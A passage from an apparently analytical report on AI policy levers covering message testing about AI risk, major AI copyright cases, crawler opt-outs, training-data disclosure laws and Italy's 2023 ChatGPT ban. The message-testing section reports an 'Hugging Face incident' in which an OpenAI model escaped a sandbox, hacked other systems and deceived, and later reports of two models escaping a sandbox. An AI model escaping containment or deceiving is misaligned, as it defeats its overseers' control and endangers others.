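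The research firm Engagious asked about particular rules. In July and August 2026 it held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a sequence that worked with all four groups:

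1. The script began with current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. It then told the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models.
3. Next came future dangers, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
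4. The script ended with six government measures.

Three of the measures were safety rules for developers: tests by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports, and a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. The others were tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers.

In the first round, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone before asking for compulsory tests. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most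 of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

Engagious did not name a sponsor for the tests or say how many people took part. Focus groups are usually small, and a person who has just listened to an hour of argument may be more agreeable than a voter at home. The firm also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation and judged many of its arguments weak, but a skilled advocate for the industry might have written a stronger script.

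### The effect of the 2026 incidents

Engagious changed its script between the two rounds. In July it used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to argue that catastrophe was worth worrying about. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August more was known about the Hugging Face incident, so the firm replaced the warnings with an account of it. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

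The change fits an earlier experiment on storytelling. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. An escaped model has no single victim, but unlike a chief executive's prediction, it is an event with a place and a date.

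The dial tests cannot isolate the effect of the incident because Engagious made two other changes that might also have helped. It replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it dehumanises them, and it acknowledged that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Most participants learned of the incident from the script, so the result does not show that it had already changed public opinion. The incident seems to have increased concern about catastrophe, but support for the six measures already existed.

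People in the industry reacted sooner. In July 2026, after reports that two of OpenAI's models had escaped a sandbox, more than 1,100 people who work at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to back ways of "deliberately pacing" the technology, according to Fortune (2026). The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, by Trippenbach and colleagues and by Social Change Lab took place before that summer, so their low scores for extinction may be out of date. Nobody can tell by how much until someone repeats the experiments.

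### Andrew Ng's objection

In a March 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) attacked the practice of message testing. He wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He was worried about organisations "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". His example was a large British study in which messages about extinction had failed while those about warfare and the environment had done better. He did not name the study, but his description matches the Social Change Lab test. He predicted a flood of such messages that would lead to bad laws. He also supported federal preemption of state laws that limit AI development.

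Some of the campaigners' own writing supports him. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They acknowledge that the death of the Raines' son, Adam, may lead people to overestimate how common such cases are. They then recommend using such stories to make AI a political issue, however rare the harm. A campaigner who follows that advice can tell a true story and still give the audience a false impression of how common the harm is.

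Companies test messages too. *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) used a randomised trial within a survey of 2,004 adults to find which arguments about AI shift attitudes in Britain, and also polled 102 members of Parliament. The consultancy Teneo, which employs all three researchers, advertises its ability to shift opinion in ways that matter to "our clients' businesses". If testing arguments is dishonest, both sides have been dishonest. It is more useful to ask whether the chosen message is accurate, as Ng does when he says that the public overestimates the environmental damage from data centers.

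Another reply to Ng is that worries about AI tend to rise together, so a campaigner who talks about children is not hiding the larger danger. The forum post similarly argues that a parent who first pays attention to AI companions may go on to learn why nobody can make such systems reliably safe. Hoes and Gilardi's first study offers some support, because headlines about catastrophe also made immediate harms seem more credible, but the effect was not significant in their third study. The parent in the forum post would also have to move in the other direction, from a present harm to a future one. Engagious got people to make that move with a script that explicitly connected the two, which a campaign that talks only about children does not do.

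## Copyright suits in the courts

Copyright owners can sue AI developers even without public support. They have brought dozens of cases, and one led to the largest known settlement of a US copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). The cases matter for frontier models because training one requires copying an enormous amount of text.

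### Where copyright applies to a model

An owner can object at four points:

- Acquisition: a developer has to get the works from somewhere. Several have downloaded books from pirate collections such as LibGen, often called shadow libraries.
- Training: the developer copies the works again while training the model, which adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to predict the next word.
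- The finished model: if users can get a song or an article back out almost word for word, the parameters arguably contain a copy.
- Output: a passage that the model writes for a user may itself infringe.

Under American copyright law, an owner who registered a work in time can recover damages without proving a financial loss. The court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. It can also forbid further copying and order the destruction of infringing copies and the equipment used to make them. The New York Times asked for the destruction of every OpenAI model that contains its articles.

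Before granting such an order, a judge has to weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. An owner is more likely to use the threat of an order to get the developer to pay for a licence to use the works. None of the American cases described here has led to the destruction of a model.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It put both sets in a central library from which staff chose books for training.

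Judge William Alsup considered each use separately in June 2025. He found the training fair because Anthropic used the books to build a model that writes new text, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies. He rejected their concern about a flood of competing books, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. He also allowed the scanning because it only replaced paper copies Anthropic owned with digital ones. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep pirated books permanently, even if it later used some of them lawfully.

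Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of other owners. About 482,000 books qualified, mainly because their owners had registered them in time. For that many works, a jury would have had to award at least $360 million and could have awarded up to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval in July 2026 and rejected objections that the sum was too small. By then authors and publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

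Besides paying, Anthropic had to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. It did not have to delete or retrain any model, buy licences for future training, or publish a list of what it trains on. The authors gave up claims over Anthropic's conduct up to August 2025 but kept the right to sue over Claude's outputs.

Developers have a practical reason to buy the books they train on, since doing so would meet Alsup's standard. If each book cost $30 to buy and scan, seven million would cost $210 million, a seventh of the settlement. Buying the books would not make a developer's model safer or more dangerous.

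### The settlement and Anthropic's finances

Anthropic announced on September 2, 2025 that it had raised $13 billion from investors, and the size of the settlement became public three days later. The payment was about 12 percent of that funding round, or 30 percent of annual revenue at the rate of roughly $5 billion a year that Anthropic reported for August. Anthropic could also pay in instalments over about two years.

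The sum was still substantial. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, so the settlement equaled the cost of perhaps one and a half such models. But a payment of that size would delay a training run only if the company could not raise the money elsewhere, and investors were eager to supply it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 four days after Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval, and it has since raised many times the settlement amount.

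The maximum award of $72 billion was more than fourteen times the company's annual revenue, so an award near it might have destroyed the company. Copyright could therefore stop a developer, but only through a very large verdict. A company facing that risk has a strong incentive to settle, and copyright owners who want to be paid would gain little by bankrupting it.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

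Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another federal judge in San Francisco, decided a similar case. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but suggested that most developers in Meta's position should lose.

Chhabria found the training highly transformative, meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the original books. The authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but in tests it produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria called this argument circular, because an owner is entitled to such fees only if the law requires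 a licence.

Chhabria thought the thirteen authors had neglected a better argument, now known as market dilution. A model trained on novels can cheaply produce endless new ones without copying a sentence. Readers who buy these will buy fewer books by people. Chhabria expected little harm to famous authors, but thought unknown ones might never get noticed. The plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of market dilution, so they lost, and his decision covers only them.

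Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren is the main objection to the dilution theory. Copyright stops people from copying an author's expression, but it has never protected authors from competitors who learned by reading their work. Chhabria replied that a teacher cannot help one pupil produce millions of competing works. The US Copyright Office supported the theory in a May 2025 report.

Dilution is the most important idea in these cases for frontier models because the harm grows as models improve. A model that writes as well as a professional could displace thousands of writers. A developer would then face the greatest liability for its most capable model. But the liability would depend on how well the model writes novels or news, and a model that writes both poorly can still help someone attack a computer network.

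The authors asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal the ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. They are also still suing over Meta's use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file usually upload parts of it to others. Meta says that any uploading was an unavoidable part of a fair use. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that evidence in the case shows a Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent some uploading.

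In September 2026 a magistrate judge in the dispute, Thomas Hixson, ordered Meta to hand over logs of the commands that staff had typed on its downloading servers. In October he told the company to identify everyone who had decided to download LibGen and another pirate library, and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of data it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Courts can evidently get detailed information out of an AI developer, in this case about who pirated what.

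### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer, a startup called Ross Intelligence. Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions and competed with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns.

A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the system. Each paired a legal question with several passages from court opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The memo writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed the following year because it could not afford the case.

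Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the District of Delaware, ruled against Ross in February 2025 over 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware and its neighbours, upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw, and to compete with it. The court accepted that training was a slightly different use, but called it "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

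Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends to chatbots. The court stressed that Ross's system retrieved existing text and generated none, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Jahner (2026) also noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes are less creative than novels and that Ross was a more direct competitor than most AI companies are. Madigan (2026) took the opposite view in the title of an article for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners: *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The court's reasoning about competition could hurt a developer whose chatbot people ask about the news instead of reading a newspaper.

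Authors Alliance, a group of writers who favour wide access to knowledge, thinks the court was wrong to protect the headnotes at all. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court mishandled the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a sentence if there are only a few ways to express the idea in it. Bibas had also counted harm to a market for AI training data against Ross. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a law professor's commentary, notes how heavily his decision relied on that finding. When the plaintiffs suing Meta claimed the same kind of harm, Chhabria rejected the argument as circular.

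### Whether the model is a copy

Within a week of each other in November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a trained model contains the works used to train it.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images. Getty abandoned its main claim during the trial because it could not show that the model was trained in Britain. It then argued that the model was itself an infringing copy that Stability had imported. Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, because the model's parameters did not store any of Getty's pictures. She found only limited trademark infringement, in early versions that reproduced Getty's watermark. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was a copy.

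Getty had trouble with its case because of where the training took place, which suggests that a developer could avoid strict copyright rules by training abroad. Parliament could change this, but copyright has been so contentious in Britain that it helped delay the government's AI bill.

In Munich, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models hold only statistical patterns and that users are responsible for what they ask for. The court ruled that lyrics memorised in the parameters are copies, even if they exist only as probabilities. EU law allows copying for data mining, which includes analysing texts, but the court decided that permanent memorisation goes beyond analysis. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output and ordered it to stop.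 OpenAI could appeal.

The two results may partly reflect different evidence, since the Munich court had seen the model reproduce the lyrics. The legal difference still matters, because if parameters contain a copy, the developer cannot solve the problem by blocking a few outputs and must obtain a licence or retrain the model to memorise less. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) showed that removing repeated passages from the training data makes a model reproduce memorised text about ten times less often. That would also reduce leaks of private information, so the Munich ruling could bring some safety benefit, though it would not address dangerous skills.

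### New York Times v. OpenAI

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles. Its complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, reproducing long passages almost word for word. OpenAI said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and misleading prompts to get these results. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined this case with about a dozen others, including one by the Authors Guild, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan.

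The publishers wanted to see ChatGPT conversations to find out how often ordinary users receive copied articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI called the order an attack on its users' privacy. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

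Researchers who study how people misuse chatbots, or come to depend on them, would value such a sample, but a protective order limits it to the publishers' lawyers and experts. The dispute may also have affected safety monitoring. While fighting the order to hand over the sample, OpenAI said it was speeding up work on privacy features, including encryption on users' devices, which could leave its staff less able to read conversations. OpenAI promised automated systems to detect dangerous use and human review of the most serious cases. It is unclear whether such systems would catch as much as direct access does.

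On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department sided with OpenAI in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The government is not a party to the case but can give the court its view. Its lawyers asserted that a successful AI industry is important to national security and that restricting language models would hold back creative and scientific progress, according to Waldvogel (2026), in *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said the Times's case rested on "a plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law". The government also warned that a ruling against OpenAI could disadvantage smaller publishers, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times*.

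Six months earlier, the White House had told Congress to leave the question to the courts. The government's filing does not bind Judge Stein. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Ross pointed the Third Circuit to the filing and that Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence; Ross lost weeks later. The national security argument could matter more if the Times wins and asks for the models to be destroyed, because Stein would then have to consider the public interest.

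Both sides have attracted mixed coalitions. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. The actors' and writers' unions, record companies, the news organisation ProPublica and the economist Joseph Stiglitz support the publishers. OpenAI's supporters include library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the investment firm Khosla Ventures, and former members of Congress Rick Santorum, a Republican, and Rick Boucher, a Democrat. The American Council of the Blind joined a consumer electronics association and a software trade group in a brief supporting OpenAI (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

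These alliances look like the one that defeated SOPA. Libraries and blind readers rely on fair use for reasons unrelated to AI, such as making accessible copies of books, and fear that a judgment against OpenAI would narrow it. Frontier safety does not unite them, and Stein does not have to rule on it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. It told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Such a ruling would change how chatbots search the web, but not how their models are trained. The publishers dispute both uses. They also deny that putting an article online gave OpenAI an implied licence to copy it, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

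The publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. If every work qualified and counted separately, damages at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion. OpenAI would dispute both assumptions, and Stein has already narrowed some claims. In November 2026 he was still considering requests from both sides to decide the main issues without a trial. Any decision is likely to be appealed.

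### Websites that close to crawlers

The suits may also have changed how others behave. AI developers collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but the file can't block them. The site can also forbid copying in its terms of service.

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training sets. In C4, one of these sets, robots.txt files barred AI crawlers from about 5 percent of all the text and 28 percent of the text from the most important and actively maintained sites. Sites added most of these restrictions within a year. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4 and often contradicted the robots.txt files.

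Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. Only 9 percent of misinformation sites did so. A developer that obeys robots.txt files will therefore tend to collect a worse sample of the news.

The timing does not show that lawsuits caused websites' restrictions on crawlers. OpenAI published the name of its crawler in August 2023, which gave websites an easy way to block it, and restrictions rose sharply immediately afterwards. The Authors Guild sued a month later and the Times that December. Website owners were also reading about ChatGPT, paying for the extra traffic from crawlers and hoping to sell licences. A researcher could isolate the effect of litigation by comparing how similar sites behaved just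 before and after an unexpected ruling.

So far the restrictions do not seem to have slowed development much. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Dongyang Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without data from sites that had opted out. Leaving out the data barely affected general knowledge, though models did worse on biomedicine when major publishers were missing. Frontier models are far larger and need more text, but their developers can also buy data or generate it with other models. Academics have fewer alternatives, and many rely on Common Crawl, a free archive of the web whose crawler many sites now also block.

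### Secrecy about training data

AI developers have become less open since 2024 by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores major developers on 100 questions about how they build models and what happens after release. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power.

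The index is weak evidence about copyright because companies prepared reports specifically for the researchers in 2024, which raised scores, and the 2025 edition used different and often harder questions. Secrecy about computing power also points to competition as a cause, since computing power has nothing to do with copyright.

Some secrecy about training data also came before the main lawsuits. OpenAI withheld all details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, citing competition and safety, months before authors first sued it. Meta published the sources for its first Llama model in February 2023, including a collection of pirated books. Kadrey and the other authors cited that list when they sued in July. Eleven days later, Meta described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Meta may have decided to withhold the details before the suit, since eleven days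 is a very short time to change a long technical report, although the timing makes it look like a reaction.

Internal Meta messages and memos that came out in Kadrey's lawsuit show that staff discussed the legal risk of using LibGen and planned not to disclose that they had trained on it. So fear of copyright claims led at least one frontier developer to conceal its training data. But Meta was concealing an act of piracy, and the public would have known less about it without the lawsuit.

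### Laws that require disclosure

Copyright owners have also campaigned for laws that make developers reveal what they train on. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by honoring owners' requests not to have their works mined. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data using an official template. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a similar summary on their websites.

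| | EU, Article 53 and its template | California, AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; older models have until August 2027 | January 2026 |
| Sources | Names of large public datasets, and the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume (less for small firms) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Number of data points, which may be an estimate |
| Copyright | Policy on opt-outs; whether the provider has licensed data | Whether the data includes protected works, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
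| Data made by AI | General description | Whether the developer used it |

Neither law requires a list of individual works, so an author often cannot tell from a summary whether a developer used a particular book. The EU template lets a provider report the size of its text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

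Safety evaluators have good reasons to want training data. A model's test score will exaggerate its ability if it has already seen the questions, and evaluators would also like to know whether a developer removed dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that models trained without texts relevant to biological weapons resisted later attempts to teach them the subject, and did about as well as other models on unrelated tasks. Such filtering may be one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer publishes a model's parameters.

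Readers cannot answer either question well from the public summaries. Someone who knows that a developer copied pages from a scientific publisher's website still does not know whether it then deleted the papers on virology. AB 2013 does require developers to say whether they cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose, but a sentence or two would satisfy that requirement.

Another part of Article 53 is more useful for safety. It requires providers to keep technical documentation, including where their data came from and how they filtered it, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Article 55 adds further duties for providers of the most powerful models, such as testing, security and incident reporting. Legislators put copyright and safety in one law, so the EU did not have to choose between them. But the copyright provisions gave the EU no new power to test or stop a model.

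### A refused exemption for safety research

Copyright can also get in the way of safety research. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for a lawful purpose. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, security researchers and academics asked for an exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. They feared being sued for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards to study it.

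The Copyright Office advised against the exemption, although the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had supported a version of it. The Office agreed that the research was important but found that the Act was not the obstacle to it. Many techniques researchers described, such as cleverly worded prompts, probably do not bypass a digital lock. Researchers mostly feared that companies would suspend their accounts or enforce terms of service against them, which an exemption from the Act would not prevent.

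The refusal therefore probably harmed safety research less than the headlines implied, but it still left researchers without a clear assurance that they were safe from claims under the Act. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues had proposed a more direct remedy, a promise by companies not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. Nothing suggests that the lawsuits over training influenced the Office's decision.

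### Who can afford to license

If courts or legislators required a licence for all training data, the largest developers would find it easiest to pay. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A startup could not afford many such deals, and it would also need lawyers to negotiate with thousands of owners. Ross had to close before any court ruled on its conduct. Engine Advocacy, which represents startups, filed a brief supporting OpenAI.

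A licensing duty would select developers by wealth rather than by how carefully they test their models, though a government might find fewer developers easier to supervise. It would also burden academics and nonprofits that build open models, which outside researchers rely on to study how AI works.

Owners reply that licensing is already routine, and the Copyright Alliance (2026) told Stein that robust licensing markets for AI training exist. Owners can also license collectively, as songwriters do through GEMA, so a small developer can deal with one organisation at a standard price. A group including the talent firm Creative Artists Agency, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, also argued in a brief that training licences are workable, though it did not formally take a side.

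Chhabria was unimpressed by the claim that payment would end AI development, because he expected companies hoping to earn billions, or even trillions, from their models to find a way to pay for the books if they needed them. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a training set that the nonprofit EleutherAI and its partners built from public domain and openly licensed text. The seven-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size. These results show that a small group can build a useful model without expensive licences, though nobody has shown that the same material would be enough for a frontier model.

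The largest developers are fighting hardest against a licensing duty, which casts some doubt on the suspicion that they would profit from one. Under Yandle's theory, a company should quietly support the rule if it expects the cost to eliminate its rivals. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta evidently value free data more than any such advantage. That could change once they have signed most of the licences they need, because a legal duty would then cost them little and fall mainly on newcomers.

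## Privacy enforcement by regulators

Copyright suits against AI developers have taken years, but the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, stopped ChatGPT there four months after the chatbot's release. It issued its order on March 30, 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft.

The Garante could act under an existing law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Every member state has an authority to enforce it. The GDPR covers almost any use of information about identifiable people, including use by foreign companies that serve people in the EU, so it applied to ChatGPT even though its drafters did not have chatbots in mind. An authority can also suspend the use of data before finishing its investigation, while a copyright owner who wants the same result has to persuade a judge.

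### The order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. In an announcement reproduced by VareseNews (2023), it objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for collecting it on such a scale to train its models. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, also lists the complaints that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and that it had no age check, although OpenAI intended it for people over 13.

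According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to respond. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy but not elsewhere, and offered to cooperate.

After a video meeting with OpenAI's executives, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by April 30.

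| Condition | A duty before training or release? | Information or institutions that safety policy can use? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice on how and why OpenAI uses personal data for training | Yes, before relaunch in Italy | A little, as a public account of the process |
| 2. Let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI got from others | Yes, and it limits later training data | No |
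| 3. Let people correct false statements about them, or erase the data if correction is impossible | Yes | A channel for reporting errors |
| 4. Show new and existing users the notice | Yes | No |
| 5. Stop citing the user's contract as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interests | Yes | A justification that the regulator can check |
| 6. Let users object to training on their own chats | Yes, and it limits later training data | No |
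| 7. Ask users' ages and turn away minors | Yes | No |
| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages by May 31 and start on it by September 30 | No, after relaunch | A plan that the regulator can check |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 | No, after relaunch | Public awareness only |

None of these conditions replaced a safety provision, because no EU law regulated frontier models yet. Only the first gave OpenAI an obvious reason to be less open, since a detailed notice gives critics more to challenge. Most were real duties, but they concerned personal information and children's access, so a chatbot could have met all nine and still explained how to build a weapon.

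OpenAI made the required changes, and ChatGPT returned to Italy in late April. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI also introduced a form that let people across the EU refuse the use of their data for training. The Italian order therefore changed the service in other countries too.

### The fine and the Irish subsidiary

The Garante went on investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had given people too little information, had not checked ages and had not run the earlier campaign. OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later it annulled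 the whole decision.

The reason was a GDPR rule called the one-stop shop. A company with a main office in the EU answers to that country's authority for data processing that affects several member states. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, and Ireland's authority recognised it as the company's EU base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and said it had sent the Irish authority its files on the continuing ones.

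The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and held that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The judge also saw a practical problem with the Garante's distinction, because a court would have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it could decide who was allowed to investigate it. Since the case was settled on this point, the judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

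Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final one of its kind in Europe. OpenAI created its subsidiary six days before the Garante's first order, which casts doubt on the suggestion in the title of PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* that the company outmanoeuvred the regulator. Even so, the ruling shows other foreign developers a way to change regulators during an investigation.

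The ruling did less to limit the power to suspend. The judge noted that any national authority can still take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. These measures can last up to three months, which would have been long enough for the negotiations of April 2023.

### Programmers during the ban

Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT gave two economists a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unaffected countries from the change in Italy, to remove the effects of anything common to all three countries.

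The main measure was whether a programmer published a release, meaning a finished version of some software. On a typical day, about 2.4 percent of programmers who listed an employer or other organisation did so. In the first two working days after the block, this share rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by 1.0 point in Italy, a difference of 1.2 points, or half the usual rate. There was no significant difference over the next three working days.

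Many Italians meanwhile looked for ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day. That week, about 9 percent more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time setting up these tools.

The result was fragile, however. Three other measures of activity did not change significantly, and no measure did for programmers who listed no organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which replaced the first paper, studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to record some output in the two working days after the ban, and project owners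 accepted more of their changes. Experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported problems. Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because the 2023 version often wrote faulty code and they could not spot the mistakes.

The halved output in the first paper is therefore poor evidence of how much harm the ban did. Even the second paper covers only four working days before the ban and four after it, just before Easter, and only code that programmers made public. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available. Programmers now rely on AI far more, so a ban today could be much more disruptive. Neither paper tried to measure how much privacy Italians gained.

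The data on circumvention may be more useful for safety policy. A national block on a website can put pressure on a company, but keeping a determined person away from a dangerous model would require withdrawing it in every country.

### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had used the same power eight weeks before the ChatGPT order. In February 2023 it stopped the American company Luka from processing Italian users' data in Replika, a companion chatbot, because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

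Early in 2025 the Garante also restricted the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot downloaded millions of times within days of its release (Garante, 2026). The companies had told the regulator, in reply to its questions, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

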